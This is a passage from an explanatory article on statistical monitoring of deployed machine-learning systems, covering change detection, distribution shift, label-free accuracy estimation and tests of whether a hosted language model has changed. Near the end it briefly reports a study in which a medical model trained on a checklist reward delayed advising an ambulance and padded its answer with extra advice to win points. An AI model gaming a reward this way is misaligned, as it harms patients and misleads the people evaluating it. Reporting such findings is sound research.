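The generalised likelihood ratio test estimates the size of the change instead of relying on a guess. For every possible starting time, it finds the size of change that best fits the results since then, and calculates how many times more probable those results are with that change than without it. It raises an alarm if the largest of these ratios passes a threshold. If a fraction q of the last n questions failed, the logarithm of the ratio is n times the divergence between a failure rate of q and the healthy rate of 10%. This comes to 12.8 for 28 failures in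 the last 100 questions and 11.5 for 325 failures in the last 2,500, so a single test can detect both large and small falls in performance. It also estimates when the change began.

*Analytical Studies of the Generalized Likelihood Ratio Technique for Failure Detection* (Chow, 1976) analysed this test on the residuals of a Kalman filter, with a simplified aircraft as the example. Every new observation adds another possible starting time for the fault, so the computation keeps growing. One simplification is to consider only starting times within a recent window, assuming that the monitor would already have found any older fault. That assumption is risky for small changes. With a window of 1,000 questions, a fall to 87% typically gives a log ratio of only 4.6, and the monitor may never detect it.

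Searching over many sizes makes false alarms more likely, so the threshold has to be somewhat higher than for CUSUM. Bartroff and Tartakovsky report that this hardly matters when the average run length is long. Lorden proved that the delay formula still holds to a first approximation for a family of distributions that includes pass-or-fail results.

The test can also check for both rises and falls, which is useful because faults do not always move a measurement in the direction engineers expect. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) tracked a measure of how varied a small language model's internal activations were during further training. When the training data contained duplicates, the measure rose, so a conventional monitor that checked only for a fall missed the problem.

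### When healthy behaviour varies more than expected

All these run lengths depend on p0 describing the healthy system correctly. In *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, the original monitoring plan set thresholds 12 to 20 standard deviations from normal, and the monitor still raised false alarms on all three healthy training runs used to check it. The healthy runs differed by more than the noise within each run. The measure was about 814.2 in one run and about 813 in the other two, while the standard deviation within a run was 0.5.

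CUSUM is particularly sensitive to such offsets because it accumulates them. Suppose the healthy service really passes 88% of questions, but the company measured its baseline on only 500. The service had about a one in ten chance of scoring 90% or more on those. If it did, a CUSUM set to detect a fall from 90% to 87% will drift upwards and raise a false alarm after roughly 5,000 questions instead of 100,000.

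Related observations cause similar trouble. Nine failures in a row are enough to trigger the score tuned to 60%. Their probability is one in a billion if the questions are independent, but one user who tries the same hard question nine times can easily produce them. Pan and colleagues warn that such dependence undermines tests that assume the order of healthy observations doesn't matter. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests looking instead for a change in how each observation depends on the ones before it. Counting only one result per user is cruder but much easier.

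### Monitors that are valid at any time

A monitor with an average run length of 100,000 questions between false alarms still has roughly a 10% chance of raising one within the first 10,000, and is certain to raise one eventually. Anytime-valid methods offer a stronger guarantee by limiting the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitor runs and however often someone checks it.

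The usual explanation is a betting game. A bettor starts with one unit of money and, before each observation, bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed, at odds that give no expected gain if it is true. In the running example, a bet on a fall to 60% multiplies the money by 0.6/0.9 = 2/3 after a pass and by 0.4/0.1 = 4 after a failure. If the pass rate is still 90%, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 4 = 1, so the bet is fair. The bettor's wealth is an e-process, a running measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 while nothing has changed, no matter when one chooses to stop. Jean Ville showed in 1939 that the wealth in such a fair game has a probability of at most 1/c of ever reaching c. A monitor that raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

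CUSUM uses the same bets, and its score is the logarithm of the same wealth, except that the score can't fall below zero. Without that floor, a bettor who stakes everything through 1,000 healthy questions has almost nothing left, and after a fall to 60% needs about 740 more questions to reach 100. A bettor can instead divide the initial unit among all possible starting times. If the share for question j is 1/(j(j+1)), the delay is about 59 questions when the fall comes after 1,000 healthy questions and about 104 after a million. CUSUM's delay stays at about 37. Dividing the initial unit gives a stronger guarantee, but the delay grows with the logarithm of the time the monitor has been running.

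A limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm can be converted into a minimum average time until the first one. Lorden proved that if a new test starts at every observation, and each test has at most a probability α of ever raising a false alarm, the first false alarm from any of them comes after at least 1/α observations on average. Recent methods called e-detectors similarly start a new bettor at every observation, and raise an alarm when the bettors' total wealth, or the largest wealth of any single bettor, reaches 1/α.

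The bets described so far require a known healthy pass rate, but conformal test martingales use ranks instead. The monitor scores each observation by how unusual it is, for example by the gap between a model's prediction and the true value, and ranks that score among the earlier ones. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely regardless of how the scores are distributed, so the monitor can offer fair bets on the next rank.

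Harmless changes in the inputs also disturb the ranks. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) therefore weights earlier observations to resemble the current inputs. A second martingale monitors only the inputs and starts the reweighting when they shift. In one experiment on medical spending data, a simulated shift in the inputs left the model's prediction intervals at least as reliable as before. The ordinary martingale still raised an alarm, but the weighted one adapted and did not. In a test on distorted images, the weighted martingale tolerated mild distortion and raised an alarm at the most severe level. The method needs the true value for each prediction, which many deployed systems receive late or not at all.

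Prinster and colleagues also measured detection delays on three datasets in which the relation between inputs and correct answers changed. With the chance of ever raising a false alarm limited to 1%, their method took an average of 116, 190 and 173 observations to detect the change. A Shiryaev–Roberts version with an average run length of 20,000 took 102, 156 and 143. The stronger guarantee increased the delay by between 13% and 22%, though the increase would differ with other settings. An earlier anytime-valid method that tracked the model's errors directly took about 540 to 800 observations.

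These guarantees depend on assumptions that even specialists can overlook. Prinster and colleagues later corrected the theorem behind their method because the original fails in an example with only three observations. The corrected version allows an observation to depend on which values came before it, but not on their order. This condition holds in the setting they used for monitoring, so their experimental results stand.

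Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, addressed a different problem: operators of text or image systems seldom know in advance what kind of change to look for. Before each observation, their method uses the earlier ones to guess what has changed, and bets on a function that should give higher values after that change. The bet's gain or loss depends on the function's value for the new observation minus its average over a fixed set of examples from before the change. In one version, a language model proposes yes-or-no questions to track. When the share of restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance rose from 52% to 88%, this version found the right question and reacted almost as quickly as a detector that was given the exact difference in advance.

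They also tried the method on clinical notes that an AI scribe had drafted for rheumatologists at the University of California, San Francisco, together with the clinicians' edits, from the 60 days before and after a known model update. Monitors that learned what to measure detected the update substantially faster than monitors with a fixed measure. The alarm was correct even though the system had improved. After the update, clinicians made fewer edits to restructure notes or remove unnecessary content, and many reported that the drafts were better.

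Zhou and colleagues proved that their method achieves the intended average run length as the number of healthy examples grows without limit. In their experiments, 30 examples were enough, which is encouraging for newly deployed systems with little history. But the average of 30 examples is typically off by almost a fifth of a standard deviation. A bettor who kept using the same function could eventually profit from that error, just as the CUSUM above accumulated the error in its 500 baseline questions.

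### Slow drift and baselines that adapt

Many monitors let the baseline follow recent behaviour, so that seasonal patterns and new users do not keep raising alarms. In a common method called exponential forgetting, the monitor moves the baseline b a small fraction λ of the way towards each day's measurement y:

b(t) = b(t−1) + λ·[y(t) − b(t−1)]

The expression in brackets is the residual, and λ is the forgetting factor. Suppose λ is 0.01, the monitor raises an alarm when the residual reaches 2 percentage points in either direction, and the pass rate falls steadily by r points a day. The baseline falls too, each day by 0.01 times the gap between it and the pass rate. The gap grows until both are falling at the same rate, so it settles at 100r points. If r is below 0.02, the gap never reaches 2 points and, leaving noise aside, the monitor never raises an alarm. At just under that rate, the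 pass rate falls by about 7 points a year, so a service that started at 90% would be passing about 68% of its questions after three years.

In general, the fastest decline that can go undetected is λ times the threshold, so faster declines can go undetected when the baseline adapts more quickly. With λ at 0.1, the limit rises to 0.2 points a day. Applying CUSUM to the residual helps because it adds up a constant gap over time. But CUSUM doesn't count gaps below a certain size, so the same calculation applies with that size in place of the threshold.

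An adaptive baseline also adjusts to sudden faults. After a drop of 3 points, the residual shrinks below 2 points within about 40 days, and the alarm clears without any repair. Conformal martingales can have a similar weakness if each new observation joins the set used to rank later ones. Prinster and colleagues stop adding observations to that set once the reweighting begins.

A second baseline, frozen at values recorded while the system was healthy, makes slow declines visible. Against this baseline, a decline of 0.02 points a day produces a 2-point residual after 100 days. A second monitor adds false alarms, but doubling each monitor's average run length between false alarms keeps the total about the same. By the delay formula, this doubling delays detection by a further ln 2/D questions, or about 2 for a fall to 60% and 150 for a fall to 87%.

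The larger burden is the staff time needed to handle the alarms. A frozen baseline also triggers alarms after intended upgrades and, if it describes live traffic, after every lasting change in what users ask. When the operator accepts such a change and records a new baseline, they may also need to rebuild statistical guarantees based on the old behaviour, as *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* notes.

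Once an operator records a new baseline, later comparisons leave out any decline that came before it. If the operator does this every quarter, and each time accepts a loss of 1.8 points because it is below the threshold, the system loses about 7 points a year without an alarm. Operators would expose this loss if they also kept the original baseline and asked for an explanation of the total change since then, as long as the original questions still test something that users need.

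## Telling a changed system from changed inputs

An alarm shows that a monitored quantity has changed, but not why. Suppose a hospital uses a model to flag patients who are likely to deteriorate, and the share it flags rises from 32% to 44% in a month. The hospital may be admitting sicker patients, in which case it needs more staff, or the laboratory feed may have started to deliver wrong values and need repair.

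In this simplified example, the model flags every patient with high lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. In an ordinary month the hospital admits 1,000 patients, of whom 200 deteriorate. Lactate is high in 160 of those 200 and in 160 of the other 800. The model therefore flags 320 patients, half of whom deteriorate. Its prediction is correct for 800 patients: the 160 it flags who deteriorate and the 640 it doesn't flag who do not.

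### Kinds of distribution shift

Write X for a patient's inputs and Y for the outcome. In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs P(X) changes, but the same inputs still carry the same risk, so P(Y|X) stays as it was. This could happen when a nearby clinic closes and its patients come to the hospital. In a label shift, the share of each outcome P(Y) changes, but patients with a given outcome look as they did before, so P(X|Y) stays the same. An outbreak that makes more people deteriorate in the usual way is an example. Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X) itself, for instance when a new treatment halves the risk for patients with high lactate. (Label shift usually alters P(Y|X) too, but only by as much as the new P(Y) implies.)

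The table adds a broken laboratory feed, which turns 120 low readings, picked at random, into high ones.

| Month | Patients flagged | Patients who deteriorate | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 320 | 200 | 800 |
| Covariate shift (new patients) | 440 | 253 | 747 |
| Label shift (outbreak) | 440 | 400 | 800 |
| Broken laboratory feed | 440 | 200 | 694 |
| Concept drift (new treatment) | 320 | 120 | 720 |

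In engineering terms, the new patients, the outbreak and the treatment are disturbances, while the broken feed is a fault. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) expresses the distinction by separating a person's actual features X from the recorded features X*. A broken feed changes P(Y|X*) but not P(Y|X). In the example, the share of patients with a high recorded lactate who deteriorate falls from 50% to 38%, so anyone who sees only the records could mistake the fault for concept drift.

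Their experiment shows how a wrong guess about the cause affects an estimate of performance. They used two established methods to estimate the F1 score of a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music service, without knowing who left. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of warnings that are right with the share of departures caught.) Importance weighting gives more weight to old cases that resemble current ones, which is correct if the population has changed. Optimal transport matches current inputs to old cases and keeps the old outcomes, which is correct if only the recording has changed. When the simulated users listened less, the average errors were 0.01 for importance weighting and 0.41 for optimal transport. When a failed database join recorded zero listening for half the users, the errors were 0.16 and 0.05. With both changes at once, they were 0.11 and 0.36,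 both larger than the 0.06 error from assuming that F1 had not changed.

### What unlabelled data cannot reveal

Three months in the table each have 440 flagged patients, with accuracies between 69% and 80%. Lactate is the model's only input, so no statistic computed from its inputs and outputs can tell these months apart. The month with the new treatment is harder for a monitor to detect, because the model's inputs and outputs are identical to those in the ordinary month.

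A two-line construction makes the limit general:

Before: X follows P, and Y = 1 with probability p(X)

After: X follows P, and Y = 1 with probability 1 − p(X)

The model's output f(X) depends only on X, so the joint distribution of inputs and outputs is the same before and after the change, even though the model's accuracy has fallen from 90% to 10%. A monitor that uses only inputs and outputs is therefore equally likely to raise an alarm before and after, however much data it collects. If its chance of a false alarm is 1%, its chance of detecting the drop in accuracy is also 1%.

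In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022), Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues proved the corresponding result for estimating accuracy. Even with complete knowledge of the old labelled data and the new inputs, an arbitrary classifier's accuracy can be determined only if further assumptions fix the new P(Y|X) uniquely. Covariate shift is one such assumption, provided the new inputs stay within the range of the old ones, and label shift is another. The two give different answers for the same data (747 and 800 in the table). *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) lists other assumptions that methods have used: that the user can say roughly which features shifted, that the new distribution of outcomes is known, or that features are independent in a specified way given the outcome. Unlabelled data alone cannot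 confirm that the chosen assumption holds.

*A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a model that predicts which patients will miss appointments at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. During severe weather, missed appointments rose by 5.5 percentage points on average, and the model's AUC fell by as much as 0.084 from an already modest 0.646. If the model receives no weather data, its inputs on a stormy day could look much the same as on any other day.

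True outcomes remove the problem, but they often come late. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) describes a simulation in which a classifier's precision (the share of its warnings that are right) fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, while none of the monitors that work without true outcomes gave a reliable signal. A detector with immediate access to the outcomes raised an alarm soon after the decline began. When the outcomes were delayed by months or years, as is realistic in mental health, it raised none before the simulation ended.

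### Why most detected shifts do no harm

The most common check that doesn't need labels is a two-sample test of whether recent and reference inputs could come from the same distribution. An operator can test each feature separately, or mix the two sets and train a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier does better than chance on cases it wasn't trained on, the distributions differ. The same test works on a model's outputs. In a simulation with breast cancer images, *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) found that comparing outputs hospital by hospital detected shifts better than pooling them, with F1 scores 1.4% to 10.3% higher.

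Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton compared many such tests in *Failing Loudly* (2019). *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2024) cites that work for the observation that input changes often barely affect performance. One reason is that tests on large samples detect very small changes. With a million records in each sample, a test will detect a rise of 0.1 years in patients' average age. The model may also give little weight to the feature that changed, or the new patients may be easy to classify.

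The size of a shift is a poor guide to its harm, even when a fault caused it. In a twelve-week illustration with simulated faults, Leest and colleagues broke the join to a table of user profiles for a substantial share of subscribers. In week 6, repairing the join would have improved predictions very little, while correcting a changed payment code would have helped most. By week 12, correcting an out-of-date record of listening activity would have lowered F1.

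False alarms take up staff time and can lead people to ignore real ones. Kaakai and Raffi (2023), in *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, built monitors that warn when a weld-inspection model at Renault receives a blurred, dark or overexposed image. An independent laboratory tested them on 11,000 images. They caught 90% to 100% of the degraded images, but 21% to 32% of their alarms were false. That share could be much higher in production, because it depends on how common degraded images are. If half the test images had vertical blur and only 1% do on the production line, only about 2% of the vertical-blur monitor's alarms would be correct.

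*A global log for medical AI* describes a trial in Vietnam of a model that warned of worsening tetanus. For one patient the researchers studied closely, clinicians confirmed 8 alerts, and another 20 were false. Clinicians dismissed 5 more, or marked them uncertain, in the six hours before the patient's condition became severe. Staff were also more likely to ignore alerts about the sickest patients. This may have been alert fatigue, in which staff learn to doubt warnings and stop responding to them, or staff may already have known how ill those patients were.

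### Estimating the harm from confidence or disagreement

An operator can estimate how often the model is now wrong instead of checking whether its inputs have changed. Garg and colleagues use old labelled cases to choose a confidence threshold, set so that the share of cases below it equals the model's error rate. If the model is wrong on 20% of cases, and 20% have a confidence below 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. If 26% of next month's cases fall below 0.7, the estimated error rate is 26%. On image and text benchmarks, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

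Another approach estimates accuracy by treating the model's confidence scores as probabilities. If a well-calibrated model gives 1,000 predictions a 90% chance of being right, about 900 should be right. But a shift in the inputs can make the model poorly calibrated. Białek and colleagues therefore train a classifier to distinguish old inputs from current ones, and use it to give more weight to old cases that look current. They refit the relation between the model's scores and the actual outcomes on these weighted cases, then apply it to the current scores and average the results.

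They tested this on 959 combinations of model and US census data, in blocks of 2,000 records. Their accuracy estimates were off by 0.97 standard errors on average, compared with 1.04 for importance weighting and 1.62 for assuming no change. Random variation alone would give about 0.8 if performance were stable, so there was little room for improvement. The method fails under concept drift, and it has no basis for estimating performance on cases unlike any in the old data. In *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (2025), Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues found that simply averaging the model's confidence scores often beat more complex estimators on synthetic data, but the ranking depended heavily on the case.

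Disagreement methods use the fact that many classifiers can fit the same training data. These classifiers tend to agree on familiar inputs and diverge on unfamiliar ones, where the training data doesn't show which of them is right. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, train a network whose last layer has a probability distribution over its weights, so each random draw of weights gives a slightly different classifier. For each of many batches of healthy data, they record the largest share of cases on which any one drawn classifier disagrees with the deployed one. Once the system is deployed, they compute the same figure for each batch of new inputs and raise an alarm if it is higher than, say, 90% of the healthy figures.

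With batches of 50 cases, the method detected 99% of harmful shifts on tissue images from other hospitals, 74% on a set of everyday photographs and 69% on heart disease records, though the last figure varied widely from run to run. With 10 cases, the rates were 89%, 40% and 38%. Nguyen and colleagues also tried the method on a model that predicts whether hospital patients will die within 14 days. When they trained the model on records from before 2018 and applied it to later ones, performance hardly changed and the method seldom raised an alarm. When they trained it on adults aged 18 to 52 and added older patients, performance fell clearly and the method detected the drop.

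The proof that disagreement corresponds to lost accuracy assumes that the correct answers have not changed. After the new treatment in the lactate example, every drawn classifier would still reflect the old risk, so they would all agree and the monitor would not raise an alert.

### Tests that respond only to harm

If some true outcomes are available, a monitor can ignore input shifts and test whether the error rate has risen by more than the operator tolerates. Podkopaev and Ramdas proposed a sequential test of this kind in 2022. Suppose the original error rate was at most 21% and the operator tolerates a rise of 5 points. The monitor then raises an alarm only when the data put the current rate above 26%, using bounds that stay valid under continuous checking. A harmless change in the patient mix does not trigger an alarm. However, Nguyen and colleagues note that this test needs the true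 outcomes for current predictions, either immediately or after a delay.

Later methods try to reduce the need for true labels. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes one from 2024, by Amoukou and colleagues, which replaces true errors with the output of a trained error estimator. This again relies on an untested assumption, that the estimator stays accurate after the shift. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a few true labels to correct an estimate based on many synthetic ones. If synthetic labels give an error rate of 8% on 10,000 recent cases, but understate it by 3 points on the 200 cases with true labels, the corrected estimate is 11%. The true labels let this method detect concept drift. Its limit on false alarms holds even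 when the synthetic labels are poor, though detection is then slower.

Most evidence for all these methods comes from benchmarks and simulated shifts. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 78 publications that present a monitoring approach or tool. Only nine evaluated it in live production, and 45 had no formal evaluation.

### Checking whether residuals depend on inputs

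Ramírez, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Fault Detection and Monitoring using a Data-Driven Information-Based Strategy*, apply the distinction between changed inputs and a changed system directly to residuals. They assume that a healthy system follows

Y = f(X) + noise

where the noise is independent of X. The residual Y − f(X) is then pure noise, and remains so if the inputs shift. If a fault changes the relation from f to g, the residual becomes g(X) − f(X) + noise, which generally does depend on X.

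Suppose a hospital model predicts how many days patients will stay, and its errors scatter equally at every age. An influx of older patients doesn't change that pattern. But if older patients start to stay longer than comparable patients did before, the errors grow with age. Ramírez and colleagues measure such dependence between a model's inputs and its errors by mutual information, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their joint distribution and the distribution they would have if they were independent. Mutual information is zero only when the inputs and errors are independent. The researchers proved that their test, which needs no examples of faults, reaches the right decision as data accumulate, and they applied it successfully to realistic simulations of aircraft engines.

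Residuals that are independent of X don't rule out every fault. A constant offset, such as the lasting speedometer error in the vehicle example, adds the same amount to every residual, so a monitor has to check the average residual as well. If f is imperfect, the residuals depend on X even in a healthy system, and the test will detect this given enough data. The additive form also doesn't suit yes-or-no outcomes. If the predicted risk is 10%, the residual can only be 0.9 or −0.1, so its possible values depend on the inputs even before the system changes.

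### Holding the inputs or the system fixed

A more direct way to separate the causes is to change one side at a time. Suppose the hospital has also updated its model. Last year's system flagged 32% of last year's patients, and today's flags 44% of today's. The hospital runs the archived system on today's inputs, and it flags 40%. The total change then divides as

44 − 32 = (44 − 40) + (40 − 32)

The changed system accounts for 4 points and the changed inputs for 8. The hospital can also run today's system on last year's inputs. If that flags 34%, the change to the system accounts for only 2 points on those patients. Both the 4-point and 2-point estimates can be right, because a change in the system may affect today's patients more than last year's.

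Probe inputs follow the second approach, so a lasting change in the answers must come from the system. But they miss changes that affect only cases unlike them, and they test only the part of the system they pass through. For example, a stored patient record tests the hospital's model, while a blood sample with a known lactate level, sent through the laboratory, also tests the analyser and the data feed.

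Rerunning an archived system covers today's cases but requires good records. The hospital imaging platform in *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) logs the inputs, outputs, time and model version of every prediction, which is most of what a rerun needs. But if the laboratory feed had already corrupted the logged inputs, the archived and current versions would receive the same wrong values and their outputs would match. The rerun has to start from the original laboratory results to expose the fault.

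| Cause | Test on inputs | Stored probes sent to the model | Logged inputs rerun on the archived model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New patient mix | Detects it | No change | No difference |
| New treatment alters the risk | No change | No change | No difference |
| Broken laboratory feed | Often detects it | No change | No difference |
| Altered model | No change | Change, if the probes are sensitive to it | Difference, if today's cases are sensitive to it |

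Neither comparison shows whether the answers are still correct. Leest and colleagues address part of this by recreating current conditions on old cases with known outcomes. They copy the observed fault onto those cases, for example by deleting the same share of values, and reweight them to match today's population using only features the fault did not affect. Then they run the model and count its errors. With missing data in the music subscription model, their accuracy estimates were off by 3.0 percentage points on average, against 4.9 for importance weighting and 13.5 for assuming no change. These experiments assumed that someone had already identified the fault. In the twelve-week illustration, the method missed a sharp decline in week 8, when the share of subscribers who left nearly doubled. The cause is unknown, but concept drift would produce such a miss.

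The tool that measures performance can change too. Many operators use a second language model to judge the first one's output. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of three commercial products that draft medical notes. Rewording the judge's instruction, with nothing else changed, raised the share of suspected errors that the judge confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. On a dashboard, that would look like a sudden collapse in the quality of the notes. Operators could detect the change by having the judge score a fixed set of notes that clinicians have already assessed, but this would not show whether the judge is reliable on today's mix of cases.

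### When the system's own use changes the outcome

Acting on a useful warning changes the outcome the model predicted. Suppose staff treat all 320 flagged patients in the ordinary month and prevent 80 of the 160 expected deteriorations. The records then match the table's row for concept drift, because the share of flagged patients who deteriorate falls from half to a quarter. Measured accuracy falls from 80% to 72%, although the model flagged the same patients and their care improved. A test for harmful shifts would raise an alarm. If engineers then retrained the model on these records, it would underestimate the danger of untreated high lactate by half and might stop producing the warnings that helped staff prevent those deteriorations.

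*A global log for medical AI* gives evidence on an early step in this process, from a model that predicts organ failure in intensive care. Staff ordered a lactate test within four hours of 74% of alarms for circulatory failure, versus 60% of comparison periods. The alarms may have prompted the tests, or staff may have independently noticed the same decline that triggered the alarms.

The model's scores also depended on how recent the last lactate test was. Among patients within eight hours of circulatory failure, the average risk score fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as the latest lactate result aged. If staff test less often when the score is low, the lack of recent results could keep it low. An earlier evaluation found only a minor effect of this kind, but it excluded periods with missing lactate measurements.

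Recording what staff did after each warning helps, but comparing treated with untreated patients is misleading because staff choose whom to treat. Withholding a random share of warnings would give an unbiased comparison, but those patients would miss warnings that might have helped them. Running the model before launch without showing clinicians its output is a safer way to collect baseline data. The PACS-AI platform requires this silent phase for every model. The baseline shows how the model performs when nobody acts on its output, and it becomes outdated as treatments and patients change.

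A monitor's scores can also feed back into the system. If a team keeps whichever prompt a judge scores highest, it favours prompts whose errors the judge overlooks, and the scores can rise while clinical quality falls. In one study that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, researchers trained a medical model on a reward that added up points from a checklist. The model could delay the decisive instruction, such as calling an ambulance, and make up the lost points with extra advice. Judged on physician-written criteria not used in training, its answers were less appropriate than those of the untrained model. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend testing each change on sealed cases not used in development, and they warn that such a set is no longer independent once its results start to guide revisions.

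## Testing whether a hosted language model has changed

Sending the same probe inputs every day rules out a change in users as the cause of different answers. A customer of a hosted language model can do this without the provider's help, but usually gets only text back. The model normally samples its words at random, so a different answer to the same question is weak evidence that the model has changed. The customer has to test whether the answers still come from the same distribution.

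Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, stated this as a hypothesis test. Write P(y|x) for the probability that the service gave answer y to prompt x when the customer recorded the baseline, and Q(y|x) for the same probability today. The hypotheses are

H0: P(y|x) = Q(y|x) for every test prompt x and answer y

H1: P(y|x) ≠ Q(y|x) for at least one of them

The customer knows neither P nor Q and has only samples from each. If the model's weights are public, the customer can instead run those weights to get the baseline, and the test then checks whether a provider serves the model it names.

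A reliable version label would make the test unnecessary. OpenAI has included in some responses a code meant to identify the configuration that produced them. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 of these codes over two months, using the same prompt and settings each time. Four of the six model names they tested included a date, which is supposed to indicate a fixed version, but each of those four returned between 37 and 163 different codes. The codes don't show whether the weights changed or only the servers, and OpenAI has since marked the field as deprecated.

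### Why identical requests get different answers

Most of the variation between answers comes from random sampling, which a customer can turn off by setting the temperature to zero. Even then, answers to identical requests often differ.

The remaining variation comes from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, 100.4 rounds to 100, and so does the next sum. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. A language model performs a huge number of such sums for every token, and graphics processors split them into pieces to save time.

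How the sums are split depends on how busy the service is. A server groups requests that arrive together into a batch, and the batch size affects the order of the additions. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) shows that in the code for attention, the step in which a model relates a token to earlier ones, the batch size determines how many pieces the sum has. A customer's answer can therefore depend on how many other people sent requests at the same moment. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes an analysis by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab that identifies this varying load as the main reason nearly all hosted models give inconsistent answers. An older explanation was that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, but the operations whose results depend on that order are rare when a model generates text.

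Other requests in the same batch can affect a mixture-of-experts model even more directly. Such a model sends each token through only a few of its many components, and Karvonen and colleagues note that the choice of components can depend on which other requests the server is processing. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites experiments in which the number and type of graphics processors also changed reasoning models' answers and accuracy, even at temperature zero.

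These tiny differences seldom change a token, but one changed token can alter everything after it. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time through a small Llama model from Meta, then repeated them under realistic load. The two answers to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but most diverged almost immediately after the first mismatch. A test that compares long answers word for word would therefore find differences even if the model had not changed.

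Providers can remove the effect of batching by fixing the order of the additions, but this slows the service. In one test by Gond and colleagues, a server handling 11 requests produced 931 tokens a second. When one of the 11 required a reproducible answer, the whole batch had to use the slower method, and output fell to 415 tokens a second. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller average slowdown of 34%. Gond and colleagues instead generate tokens the fast way, recheck them in groups of fixed size and redo any that differ, so that only requests that need reproducible answers are slowed much.

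Until such methods are common, a customer has to treat serving noise as normal. The baseline should cover the conditions of later tests, since one recorded only at night may not reflect how the service behaves at its busiest hour.

### Rerunning a benchmark

The most familiar check is to rerun a set of questions with known answers, as researchers did in a 2023 comparison of ChatGPT versions. A lower score is easy to interpret, and the check requires only the old score as a baseline.

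Benchmarks are expensive to repeat, however. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* mentions a project that ran a benchmark on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Benchmark scores also discard most of the information in an answer, since a model may phrase everything differently and still get the same questions right. Gao and colleagues add that benchmark audits usually take the model's most likely token at each step and ask for short answers, whereas many customers sample long ones. A change in the probabilities of less likely tokens could therefore affect users without changing the benchmark score.

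### Comparing whole answers

Gao and colleagues compare the answers themselves, without judging whether they are correct. Their test needs a measure of similarity k between two answers to the same prompt, and they count the positions at which both have the same token. If y and y′ are baseline answers and z and z′ are today's, the distance between the two distributions is

MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2·E[k(y, z)]

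MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy, and E means the average over random draws. The formula measures how much more answers resemble others from their own period than those from the other period. Suppose a model used to answer a question with "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, and now answers "yes" 90% of the time. Two old answers match with probability 0.5, two new ones with probability 0.82, and an old and a new one with probability 0.5. The distance is 0.5 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.32.

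With this measure, the distance depends only on how often each token appears at each position. Suppose a model used to answer "red car" or "blue bus" equally often, and now answers "red bus" or "blue car" equally often. Each word is as frequent in its position as before, so the distance is zero however many answers the customer collects. Gao and colleagues also tried measures that can in principle detect any difference, but these needed many more samples. For example, a test that relies on exact repeats may have none to count if the customer collects only a few long answers per prompt.

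In their main experiment, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts that asked a model to continue a fragment of a Wikipedia article. They collected an average of ten answers per prompt, each up to 50 tokens long. They altered five models by storing the weights at lower precision or by adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies generated text. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median power, or detection rate, of 77.4%. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It also detected further training on code more than half the time, although none of the prompts involved code.

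They then tested 31 endpoints from nine companies in the summer of 2024. An endpoint is one company's service for one model, and each of these was advertised as one of four Llama models with public weights. Since 16-bit weights are common and generally accepted, the researchers flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions. Eleven endpoints failed. Perplexity's failed on every set of prompts, and for one model, its answers differed from those of the published weights about as much as the answers of a different model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, did.

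Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to unofficial resellers of well-known models and cautions that a pass doesn't certify that a reseller is serving the model faithfully, because the test covers only the sampled prompts. A changed model may also pass because the sample was too small.

Much shorter answers can be enough to detect a complete change of model. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to pick a letter, number or colour from a list. Even when told to choose at random, models pick some options more often than others, and those options differ from model to model. Using five such prompts, each sent 50 times, their test detected most substitutions among 16 models, including substitutions within the same family. An audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents on the four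 models for which they calculated costs.

### Tracking log probabilities

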